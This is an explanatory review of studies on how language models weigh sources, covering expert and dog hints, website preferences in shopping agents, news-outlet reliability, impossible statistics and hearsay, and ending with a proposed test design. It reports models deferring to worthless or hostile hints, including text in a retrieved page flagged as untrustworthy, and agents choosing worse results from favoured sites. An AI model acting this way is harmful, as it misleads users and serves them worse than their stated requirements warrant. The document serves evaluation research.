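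When nine experts gave a wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave the same wrong answer 36.5% of the time. They followed nine mistaken language models 16.0% of the time, and friends had about the same influence as language models. Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway, since the models got 10–12% of the reading questions wrong on their own. On moral questions, the models followed mistaken experts 63.9% of the time and mistaken language models 38.7%.

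In another experiment, models answered questions on their own and then saw opposite answers from one person and one language model. They seldom changed their answers. When they did, they sided with an expert over the language model in 91% of cases on reading questions, 95% on reasoning questions and 81% on moral questions. When the person was a friend instead, they more often sided with the language model.

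These results are not as bad as they look, because the models saw each question separately and couldn't have known that the experts' answers were worthless as evidence. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the log-odds shift on reading questions. Nine mistaken experts produced a shift of 7.97, nine language models 3.70 and nine friends 2.31. An ideal judge would shift by the same amounts if the sources were independent and each expert was right 71% of the time, each language model 60% and each friend 56%. Real experts are probably right more than 71% of the time in their own field, though they may share some of their mistakes.

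The defence is weaker for reading questions, because the passage contains the answer. An expert on banking has little advantage in reading a paragraph about the Central Bank of India. Still, if nine people all read it differently from you, you have good reason to read it again. The models could not do so in writing, because they had to answer with a single word.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 small and medium-sized models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, and added a line naming the answer that someone favoured. They varied that person's expertise, which in medicine ranged from first-year student to board-certified physician.

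The models generally deferred more to people of higher rank. A small DeepSeek model answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 when a physician did. It rose by 38 points when the physician endorsed the right answer. The model also became more confident when the physician endorsed a wrong answer, as one would expect of any judge who treats a physician's word as strong evidence.

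Someone who can't answer a question should usually trust a person who can, so this deference may be reasonable, though Mammen and colleagues treat it as a weakness. Without help, the models answered 18–36% of the algebra questions correctly, and guessing among the five options would give about 20%. The researchers also conclude that models built for step-by-step reasoning are just as easy to mislead, but they read each answer directly from the probabilities that the model gave to the options, without letting it work through the problem.

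The models' treatment of first-year students is harder to defend. When a first-year student endorsed the right answer on the same medical questions, accuracy fell from 62% to 54% for Gemma 2 9B and from 63% to 54% for Gemma 3 12B. An ideal judge would move away from the student's answer only if students did worse than chance, which is implausible. The models may have treated the student's opinion as a sign of a trick question.

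Mammen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They gave models correct answers written in the style of an expert or a beginner, without saying who had written them, and calculated the average difference in activations. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer to a medical question, subtracting this difference as the model answered brought its accuracy back towards normal. This suggests that the models represent expert style and expert titles in related ways. But the subtraction would presumably also weaken the influence of physicians who are right.

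### Names that the models know

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with real news outlets, journals and online shops. Each model had to choose the better of two versions of the same news story or research summary, which were worded differently and attributed to different sources. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed with one another.

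Many of these preferences depended sensibly on the subject. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. There were odd exceptions. For papers on computational linguistics, for example, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist machine translation conference.

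The models were less consistent when the researchers replaced the names with credentials. They reliably favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of citations to a journal's recent papers. But they often treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. Both give the same information, so no default can justify the difference. A model can also fail to recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1 nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its full name, but 53% when given its handle on X.

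Asking models which sources they trust is a poor way to predict which ones they will favour. GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when Khan and colleagues asked it directly, but favoured those with more followers when it chose between stories. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences between two kinds of source with their choices between tables from those sources. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model significantly preferred one kind when asked and the other when choosing.

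Khan and colleagues also used real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news. The articles covered 3,855 events, and each model had to choose one of three articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and showing them the outlets' names strengthened this tendency. When the researchers swapped the names, the models often chose a right-leaning article that was now attributed to a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

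An outlet's reputation can be a fair reason to trust an article's quotations and figures, but not to prefer its writing or reasoning. The experiment doesn't separate these influences. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the imbalance worse. A user may have good reasons for wanting the source ignored, and a model's default preference should yield to that request.

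The origin of these preferences is unclear. The researchers searched ten collections of training text to check whether models favour outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards", and found no consistent link. Fox News often appeared near the phrase but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often and ranked high.

Instructions worked better when they told the model what to look for. In a test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when the prompt asked it to prioritise price. When asked to prioritise delivery speed, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. However, these sellers were mostly unknown, so the model had few preferences about them to overcome.

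### Shopping, hotel and paper searches

In the experiments above, the researchers chose what the model would see. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues instead let 12 models search the live web for 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. For each search, the models saw up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address, and selected those worth showing to the user.

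If a model often selects Walmart, Walmart may have better products or appear higher in the list. To allow for this, Song and colleagues had another model check which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. They compared only results from the same list that met exactly the same requirements. They also reran each list, shifting the results until each had appeared in every position, so that they could compare two results in the same position. From these comparisons they calculated a rating for each website that accounted for which websites it had competed against, much as chess ratings account for a player's opponents.

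The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the 12 models for some common websites. A score of +10 means a model would select the site's results 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable results from an average site.

| Search | Website | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Products | YouTube | −35 | −12 |
| Hotels | Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
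| Hotels | Expedia | −21 | −3 |
| Hotels | Facebook | −52 | −19 |
| Papers | arXiv (a site for preprints) | +16 | +34 |
| Papers | Medium (a blogging site) | −26 | −5 |

These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met all the requirements that the other met, plus one more, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of them. The agent typically selected the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a website the agent preferred and the better one came from a website it avoided. The figure was 2% when the websites were swapped, and 19% when both results came from websites the agent had no clear preference about.

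Some of these choices may have been better for the user than they look. Many of the avoided websites are social media or video sites, such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. A video about a kettle might match every requirement in a request, but the user can't buy the kettle from it. Someone looking for a research paper probably doesn't want a blog post about it. The requirements didn't capture this, so a result that met one more of them wasn't always the better choice. This doesn't justify avoiding Expedia, as half the models did, because people can book hotels there just as they can on Booking.com.

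The researchers hid all web addresses and source names to test whether a website's name mattered, and the models' preferences weakened. Restoring this information raised the scores of preferred websites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided websites by 5.9. Most of this change came from the web address alone.

They also took pairs of equally suitable results and swapped their web addresses. With every model and every kind of search, the same text did better with a preferred address, although three of the hotel results were not statistically significant. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was 27 percentage points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers. For Llama 4 Maverick, it was 65 points for products.

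The address affects the choice in the swap test, but the choice may still be reasonable, because a YouTube address suggests that nobody can buy the product on that page. Preferences between real shops may be much weaker. Llama 3.1 8B chose the result with the preferred address 72% of the time in the swap test. In a separate test with a somewhat different set-up, it chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress only 54–57% of the time when the products were equally suitable.

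### How a source becomes a shortcut

The agents' preferred websites also tended to supply results that met more of the users' requirements. Among the 20 most common websites, the correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. A model may therefore have learned in training that some websites usually have what people want. Song and colleagues tested whether training could produce a preference in this way.

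The researchers trained models with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model a better and a worse response to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. Each of the 5,000 training examples asked the model to choose between two products, one of which met one more requirement than the other. The products carried invented shop names, such as Kelto and Varnis. When Kelto had the better product in 80% of the examples, the trained models later chose Kelto about 70–75% of the time between equally suitable products. They chose it 25–29% of the time when it had the better product in 20% of the examples, and showed no preference after an even split.

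The models' preference for Kelto had some basis, since Kelto did have better products in training. Using that record to break a tie does no harm, and it is reasonable when the listings leave something out. It is a mistake when the name outweighs a visible difference, as it did when agents passed over results that met more of the user's requirements.

Rebalancing the training examples can also remove an existing preference. Before training, three models chose products from Amazon over equally suitable ones from eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54–63% of the time. After training in which Amazon had the better product in half the examples, they chose Amazon 50–52% of the time.

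A source's name has more influence when other information is missing. In one example, the agent was asked for a *Star Wars* shirt under $50 and given two listings without prices. It chose Walmart's listing over eBay's partly because Walmart was "more likely to have under-$50 pricing". That guess is reasonable, but it should stop mattering once the prices are known. Song and colleagues therefore added the same suitable price to both listings. Separately, they told the agent either that the web address had no relation to the price or that the less favoured shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the product from the preferred website.

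| Model | No change | Same price added | Told that address is irrelevant | Told that other shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Guesses about price seem to explain most of Tulu 3 8B's preference. They explain very little of Qwen3.5 27B's, since that model still chose the preferred website 93.6% of the time when the prices were equal. As with the news articles, telling the models to disregard the source had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop was cheap worked better, but the person writing that instruction has to know which shop the model avoids, and that shop may not be cheap.

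## Do models trust accurate sources more than inaccurate ones?

To trust accurate sources more, a language model has to estimate how accurate each source is and then use that estimate in its answers. It can fail at either step. A model's information about a newspaper comes mostly from its training data, but an experimenter can also state a source's accuracy in the prompt, or list the source's past predictions and what happened. Researchers have tested all three kinds of information, and models' success depends heavily on which kind they have.

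### News outlets that models know from training

Suppose a model estimates that Haiti had 40 pupils per teacher in 1984, and a user then says that a newspaper reports a figure of 80. The model should move further towards 80 if the newspaper is usually accurate than if it is often wrong. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, in about 670,000 trials.

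The researchers used 4,248 questions with numeric answers, including trivia, real web searches, American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. The sources were 132 news outlets, each with a reliability score that combined several existing sets of ratings. In each trial, the model first answered the question itself. The researchers then told it an outlet's supposed answer and asked the question again. They created the outlet's answer by multiplying the true one by a third, a half, one, two or three, so only about one in five was correct.

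The main measure, *source discernment*, is the rank correlation between an outlet's reliability and the size of the change in the model's answer. It would be 1 if a more reliable outlet always produced a larger change, and 0 if reliability made no difference. The overall correlation was 0.03, and no model scored above 0.06.

However, a score near 1 was never possible, because the researchers measured each change in the units of the question. A model's answer might change by 2 for the number of a spider's legs and by two million for a country's population, regardless of the outlet. Another of their measures avoids this problem by comparing only trials with the same question and the same claim. It is the share of comparisons in which the more reliable outlet produced the larger change, with ties counted as half. Chance is 50%, and every model scored 51% or 52%, so the more reliable outlet produced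 the larger change only about 2 to 4 percentage points more often than the less reliable one did.

Ignoring reliability did not hurt the models' accuracy in this experiment, because Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned claims to outlets at random, which made the reliable outlets wrong as often as the unreliable ones. But the models had no information about the random assignment, so it doesn't justify ignoring reliability. A better justification is that the reliability scores describe news reporting in general, and a website that slants its political coverage may still copy a World Bank figure correctly. This makes it hard to calculate how sensitive the models should be to the source, though the right amount is unlikely to be close to zero. In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, most agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source.

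The models might also have given little weight to an outlet's reliability because only the user said that the outlet had given the answer. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that a web search had confirmed that the outlet gave the answer, or presented the answer as a search snippet. Neither change made the models more sensitive to reliability.

Larger and newer models were better at judging the claims themselves. When a model's first answer was right and the outlet's was wrong, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53%. But size and age made no difference to how well models judged the outlets. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice an implausible figure, but can't make up for knowledge about particular outlets that it didn't learn in training.

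How far a model should defer also depends on what it already knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that no rule based on the source alone was the best policy for any of the nine models it studied. Five models had a range of competence in which advice from a source prone to near misses lowered their accuracy, however reliable the source was. An ideal judge can't lose accuracy on average by hearing advice, because it can ignore the advice. Compared with such a judge, Llama 3.1 8B lost up to 21 percentage points of accuracy and Gemma 4 31B up to 26.

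### Ratings that models give but hardly use

Language models have some information about which outlets are reliable. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2024) had eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate news outlets. The models could rate most of them, although larger models more often declined because they had too little information. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe such ratings as moderately similar to people's ratings.

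*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings of news sites with those of two organisations that assess such sites, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. In a statement about the research, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, Sapienza University says the models' ratings resembled the experts', at least on the surface, but that the models reached them differently, through keywords and other signals associated with reputation or ideology. In a related experiment, people relied more on a text's rhetoric, style and emotion.

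A rating based on keywords can still be right. If certain words are more common in accurate reporting, using them is a crude form of earned sensitivity. But a dishonest website can easily copy the vocabulary of a reputable one.

Ashkinaze and colleagues had each model rate an outlet from 0 to 1 before reconsidering its answer, to test whether the models didn't know which outlets were reliable or didn't use what they knew. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outlets' actual reliability scores, so the models had a fair idea of which outlets to trust. The correlation between a model's ratings and the size of its changes was 0.46, even though the prompt told it to change its answer more for outlets that it rated highly. The models therefore fell short both in judging reliability and in acting on their judgments, and the correlation between actual reliability and the size of the changes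 was only 0.089.

The figure of 0.46 is hard to interpret. It has the same problem of units as the main measure, so it probably understates how well the models followed their own ratings. But the models saw the outlet's claim before they rated the outlet, and may reasonably have given a lower rating to one that had just made an implausible claim. Some of the 0.46 could therefore reflect the claim instead of the outlet's reputation.

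Asking for a rating first still raised source discernment from about 0.03 to 0.089. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating also raised it, but the models then changed their answers too readily and gave up more correct ones. Models kept more of their correct answers when the prompt told them to check their original answer first. Asking them to think step by step improved how they responded to true and false claims. All of these changes are easy to make, but none of them made the models good at distinguishing between outlets.

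### Popularity as a substitute for reliability

The models responded more to an outlet's popularity than to its reliability. The correlation between popularity and the size of the change was 0.07, about twice the figure for reliability but still very small. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured popularity with a score based on links between websites. They chose equal numbers of high- and low-reliability outlets at each of three levels of popularity, so the popular outlets were no more likely to be reliable than the others.

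They suspect that the models learned to use popularity as a shortcut. Training text contains far more about a famous newspaper than about an obscure one, and fame is much easier to learn from text than accuracy. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, models preferred newspapers with larger circulations, which fits this explanation.

The models' own ratings show that they had information about the outlets beyond how famous they were. They therefore had less reason to rely on popularity than a judge who knows nothing else about a source, for whom it may be a reasonable default. Relying on popularity is also unfair to small, accurate outlets, because it gives them less credibility than their records deserve.

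### Advice from a professor, a friend and a dog

A model may know little about an outlet's record, but it should know that a dog can't answer exam questions. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small models (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B) multiple-choice questions with hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)". In other versions, the hint came from a friend or a professor. Each model could reason in writing before it answered. For each model, the researchers chose 800 pairs of a question and a suggested answer, and collected up to 500 responses to each version to estimate probabilities.

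Professors had the most influence, while friends and dogs had almost the same. One of Qwen's explanations included "I must trust the Dog's intuition." In Qwen and Gemma, the dog's hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. With four options, an ideal judge would respond this strongly to an adviser who was right at least 71% of the time.

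The shifts had the form that Bayes' rule requires but were the wrong size. On average, a hint added about the same amount to an answer's log-odds whether the model had first given that answer a probability of 10% or 90%. It also left the relative odds of the other answers roughly unchanged. Models were easier to sway on some questions than on others, whoever gave the hint. In Gemma, for example, the shifts caused by hints from dogs and from friends had a correlation of 0.89.

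A person who mentions a dog's opinion may be hinting at their own, so the models may have been deferring to the user. To test more directly whether models use reliability, Guo and colleagues described a predictor with a stated accuracy, using nine values from 0% to 100%. By the formula for questions with several options, raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the log-odds shift. It added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, about 25% and 7% of that amount.

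Both models also moved *towards* the suggested answer when the predictor's stated accuracy was at or below chance (25%), even at 0%. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* B, the log-odds of B fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A suggestion of B from a predictor who is always wrong gives the same information, but the models didn't treat it that way.

When the researchers attributed hints to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the log-odds still rose by 0.44 in both models. This is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it seems, because the hint is worded as what the malicious actor *thinks*, and a liar may privately know the right answer. The results for document searches are harder to explain away. When hints from dogs and professors appeared in what looked like a retrieved web page, a warning not to trust the page reduced the shift by 1 to 2 but left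 it well above zero.

### How training could reward bad advice

Guo and colleagues propose that a common training method could make models follow hints from worthless sources. The method rewards the model for certain answers and penalizes it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the model is rewarded whenever it picks the suggested answer, the best policy adds a fixed amount to that answer's log-odds. This amount is the reward divided by the weight of the penalty, so it is the same for all sources whose hints receive the same reward.

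The researchers tested this idea on a small network with 800 invented questions and two sources. Hints from the strong source were worth a log-odds shift of 1, while those from the weak source carried no information. The researchers first trained the network to respond correctly to both sources, then rewarded it equally for following either one, with a reward of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.6. In theory, this should add 1/0.6, or about 1.67, to the suggested answer's log-odds.

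After this training, the network's answers moved substantially towards the weak source's, though it still followed the strong source more. The final shift differed somewhat from the theoretical amount, partly because training also changed the network's answers to questions without hints. These changes helped make the network easier to sway on some questions than on others, as in the real models.

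Real training might reward hint-following by accident if the people who grade responses prefer answers that agree with them. Guo and colleagues couldn't check whether this had happened because they didn't have the intermediate versions of the three models. The mechanism explains only part of their results. Adding the same amount for every source would explain why a useless predictor gets a positive response, but the difference between the responses to predictors with 5% and 95% accuracy should still be 5.89. Something else must have made Qwen and Gemma so insensitive to the stated accuracy.

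Larger models can move toward advice from a source with a good stated record and away from advice from a source with a bad one. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 with advice from a physician whose history of successes was stated. When this history was very good, correct advice raised the models' accuracy by 7 to 17 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 6 to 10. When the physician had no past successes, even correct advice lowered the accuracy of all three models, with a drop of 14.3 points for GPT-4o.

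The paper presents this as a weakness, since a false record could mislead the models. An ideal judge who believed the record would also do roughly the same, because someone who has been wrong every time may be doing worse than chance. The models would be at fault if they moved further away than the record justified, or if they had good reason to doubt it.

### Bets after ten checked predictions

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed models each source's track record. In one task, the model saw ten predictions of heart disease by a cardiologist and ten by an algorithm, along with each patient's real outcome, and then had to bet $100 on which of them would get the next case right. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the researchers varied whether the cardiologist or the algorithm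 was more accurate. Other tasks included predicting students' results, criminals' reoffending and air traffic.

Eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic took this test in mid-2024. The expert and the algorithm each predicted better half the time, so a good judge would have chosen them equally often. The models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time for predictions about students' results or reoffending. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms and gave them neutral names, the models as a group had no consistent preference, so the labels probably caused the bias.

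A reasonable judge could back an algorithm with a worse record than an expert's, because ten predictions are a small sample and the judge may already have had a good opinion of algorithms. Suppose the judge gives its general impression of each kind of predictor the same weight as ten observed predictions, as in the example of the pharmacy colleges. If the expert then gets nine right and the algorithm five, the judge should back the algorithm only if it had expected algorithms to be right over 40 percentage points more often than experts. If its impression had the weight of 40 predictions, it would still need to have expected an advantage of more than 10 points.

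The models' own statements don't support this defence. When the researchers asked the models to rate their trust in experts and algorithms on 27 tasks, every model rated experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. A judge who sincerely held that opinion should have been even more willing to back an expert with the better record.

Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each family. The table shows their statistical results as the chance that a model would back the more accurate predictor in a typical task.

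| Models | Expert more accurate | Algorithm more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, January 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The newer models mostly chose the source with the better record, and their remaining preference for algorithms was only borderline significant. Bo and colleagues attribute much of the change to better mathematical reasoning. The models' stated ratings of experts and algorithms also became almost equal on average, but they rated the algorithm higher more often than the expert.

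This test was easy because a model can pass it by counting correct predictions and choosing the predictor with nine right out of ten over the one with five. It doesn't have to decide how much more to trust the better predictor, which is what Guo and colleagues measured.

### Impressive statistics that cannot be true

A model often doesn't know how accurate a source has been, and has to judge it by the quality of its report. Suppose an analyst surveys 2,400 customers and reports that a company keeps 75% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. That interval is nearly 60 times too narrow. With that many customers, it should extend about 1.7 percentage points either side of 75%.

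Pradhan and Goley put reports like this into simulated workplace discussions among four sources. The analyst disagreed with some or all of the others, and a model had to give its own estimate. When the analyst disagreed with all the others, describing a suitable method moved the models' estimates towards the analyst's, and adding valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much movement as valid ones. They should have added none, because a source who reports impossible figures has been careless or dishonest.

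Some technical language had little effect on the models' judgments. An analyst who described a method that didn't suit the problem had little more influence than one who described no method.

The average of 74% combines three subjects, and the flaw was more obvious in some than in others. The confidence interval came from the easiest subject, a venture capital discussion, where both models correctly gave the impossible statistics almost no credit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the analyst 44% of the total influence on its estimate when the report described only the method, 44% when it added impossible statistics, and 66% when it added valid ones. GPT-5.4's figures were 45%, 46% and 62%.

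In the marketing discussion, the flaw was a p-value smaller than the study's design allowed. Even when the researchers showed models this report alone and asked for a statistical review, no model found the flaw more than 23% of the time. Models that miss it in a discussion therefore show a lack of knowledge more than misplaced trust.

The public health discussion is the best evidence that models can find a flaw and still fail to act on it. The analyst claimed a correlation of 0.97 between virus levels in wastewater and clinical cases, higher than the accuracy of the measurements permits. Five of the six models identified this problem at least 75% of the time when they reviewed the report alone. Yet in the discussion, the analyst had slightly more influence on all six models when claiming the impossible correlation than when claiming a valid one, perhaps because a higher correlation sounds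 more convincing.

Pradhan and Goley examined the internal activity of two of the models for an explanation. When a model read the report alone, they could tell from this activity whether the statistics were valid. During the four-way discussion, they could no longer tell reliably, although they could still detect whether the method was suitable.

The researchers also tried warning the models. Telling them to think critically had almost no effect. Telling them to check whether each source's statistics were consistent mostly made them more distrustful in general, and their reliance on valid and impossible figures fell by similar amounts. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception, since its reliance on impossible figures fell much further. Finally, the researchers gave the models a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. In the table, 0 means the model followed the other sources and 1 means it followed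 the analyst.

| Model | Impossible statistics: no warning | Impossible statistics: checklist | Valid statistics: no warning | Valid statistics: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
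| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that even the checklist caused blanket scepticism seems too pessimistic. The gap between reliance on valid statistics and reliance on impossible ones widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 trusted valid statistics almost as much as before. But two models relied *more* on impossible statistics, and writing such a checklist requires already knowing what is wrong with the report.

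### "Someone said"

The vaguest attribution is to "someone". If you see wet ground and people with umbrellas, you will probably conclude that it has rained. You should be less sure if you learn that there is a water-splashing festival nearby. If you only hear about the festival from someone, your confidence should usually fall by less, because the report could be false.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models give a fact less weight when it is hearsay. It used 240 everyday situations, each with one new fact that made a conclusion more likely and one that made it less likely. The prompt introduced each fact either as "something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 configurations (models with particular settings), including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

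When the prompt stated the fact directly, the average probability moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points. Attributing the fact to "someone" reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. In GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, it fell from 25.3 to 19.9 points.

Jhang doesn't claim that this discount is too large or too small, because the dataset shows only which way each fact should move a belief. A rough calculation, which assumes that a false report would leave the model's belief unchanged, suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol acted as though 79% of such remarks were true, a plausible rate for everyday conversation.

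But a single level of trust in "someone" doesn't explain the details. GPT-6.1 Sol discounted facts for the conclusion by about 10% and facts against it by about 33%. It also moved in the wrong direction slightly more often when the fact came from "someone", in 11.7% of cases compared with 9.2%. Ordinarily, allowing for an unreliable speaker should make the movement smaller without reversing it.

### Why the results differ

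These experiments seem to disagree about whether models use reliability at all, partly because only some of them showed the model a source's record. GPT-5 was hardly more sensitive than GPT-3.5 Turbo to the reliability of news outlets, but it was among the models that followed the displayed records of experts and algorithms. To use an outlet's reputation, a model has to recall it without prompting and decide that it matters. Bo and colleagues showed the model the record and asked about it directly.

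Stating a source's accuracy gives a model less information than showing the source's record. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares how models weigh old evidence against sixteen new observations. When the models could reason in writing and saw the old evidence as a list or a summary of counts, they generally weighted it by the number of cases it contained, as Bayes' rule requires. When the prompt stated only a rate, they had to guess how much evidence lay behind it. Different models made different assumptions, and even the same model could choose different rules in different attempts. This could help explain why Guo and colleagues found such a weak response to stated accuracy, although their models were also much smaller.

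Larger and newer models were better at following a displayed record and at noticing implausible claims, but not at using what they remembered about outlets. Guo and colleagues tested only models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), because running larger ones so many times would have been too expensive. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the models most people use. The news experiment included much larger models, but none newer than GPT-5.

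The form of the question can change the result as much as the source does. Ashkinaze and colleagues presented one outlet at a time and, in the basic version, asked only for a number. Bo and colleagues asked for a choice between two predictors, so even a slight preference for the better one could decide the bet. Jhang found that asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the movement by 13.7 points in the small model OLMo 2, nearly three times the effect of adding "Someone said that". In GPT-6.1 Sol, the same change reduced it by only 2.5 points, less than half the effect of adding those words.

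## How can one test whether a model's trust in sources is earned?

Changing the name on a claim changes both who is speaking and how reliable the speaker seems to the model. Suppose a model considers a claim 50% likely, but raises this to 80% when a Swiss man makes the claim and to 65% when a Romanian man does. A judge who believed that Swiss men are right about such things 80% of the time and Romanian men 65% would give the same answers. Some pair of beliefs about reliability will fit almost any pair of answers. Because of this *identification problem*, even a large effect of a name doesn't by itself show prejudice.

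Psychologists have met the same problem in research on *motivated reasoning*, or reasoning towards a conclusion one would like to be true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common experiments. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its reported conclusion suits the person's politics. In the other, they give everyone the same information but vary whether the person's own party or its rival endorses it. Researchers often attribute any difference in judgment to political motives, but Tappin and colleagues argue that these changes also alter other things that affect people's reasoning. For example, a voter may sincerely think that her own party has better judgment.

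Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found that an endorsement from people's own party moved their voting intentions on American ballot propositions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. This could reflect either blind loyalty or sincere trust in the party, since both would produce the same behaviour. Little and Nunnari cite Druckman and McGrath (2019), among others, on this "observational equivalence" of rational and motivated learning.

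The problem also affects research on language models. Bajaj and Tiganj concluded that the models' shifts towards experts showed "pure sensitivity to source framing", but no information available to the models indicated that these experts were right only half the time.

Little and Nunnari point out that nobody can tell whether a change of belief followed Bayes' rule without knowing how reliable the information was. One solution is to give the judge information whose reliability the experimenter controls, such as answers from a source with a known track record.

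### A test with supplied records

The following procedure measures both how well a model uses track records and how much it responds to identity.

1. Choose questions with two possible answers, in a field where the experimenter can check every answer. Keep those on which the model is unsure, with a probability between 20% and 80% for each answer.
2. Invent several sources and give each a record that lists its past answers in this field beside the correct ones. Pair every identity with every record.
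3. Ask the model for a probability without a source. Then ask again, in separate requests, with each source naming an answer.
4. Convert the probabilities to log-odds and subtract the figure without the source from the figure with it. The result is the measured shift.
5. Plot the measured shifts against those that the records justify, and fit a straight line. An ideal judge's line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.
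6. Compare identities that have the same record. The ideal difference is 0.
7. Repeat the test with longer records.

With two possible answers, a source that is right with probability r justifies a shift of log(r/(1 − r)) in the log-odds of the answer it gives. When the model's actual shift is plotted against the justified shift, the slope measures how strongly the model responds to differences between sources' records. The intercept measures how far the model moves towards an answer from a source that is right half the time, even though that answer provides no evidence.

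Counting how often a model adopts a source's answer is easier than measuring how far the source shifts the model's log-odds, but it doesn't show how much the model trusts the source. A shift of 1 can raise the probability a model gives the source's answer from 45% to 69%, which changes the model's answer, or from 10% to 23%, which doesn't. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributed false claims to sources with various stated accuracies, and models adopted the claims more often as the stated accuracy rose. The models moved in the right direction, but this result doesn't show whether they moved far enough.

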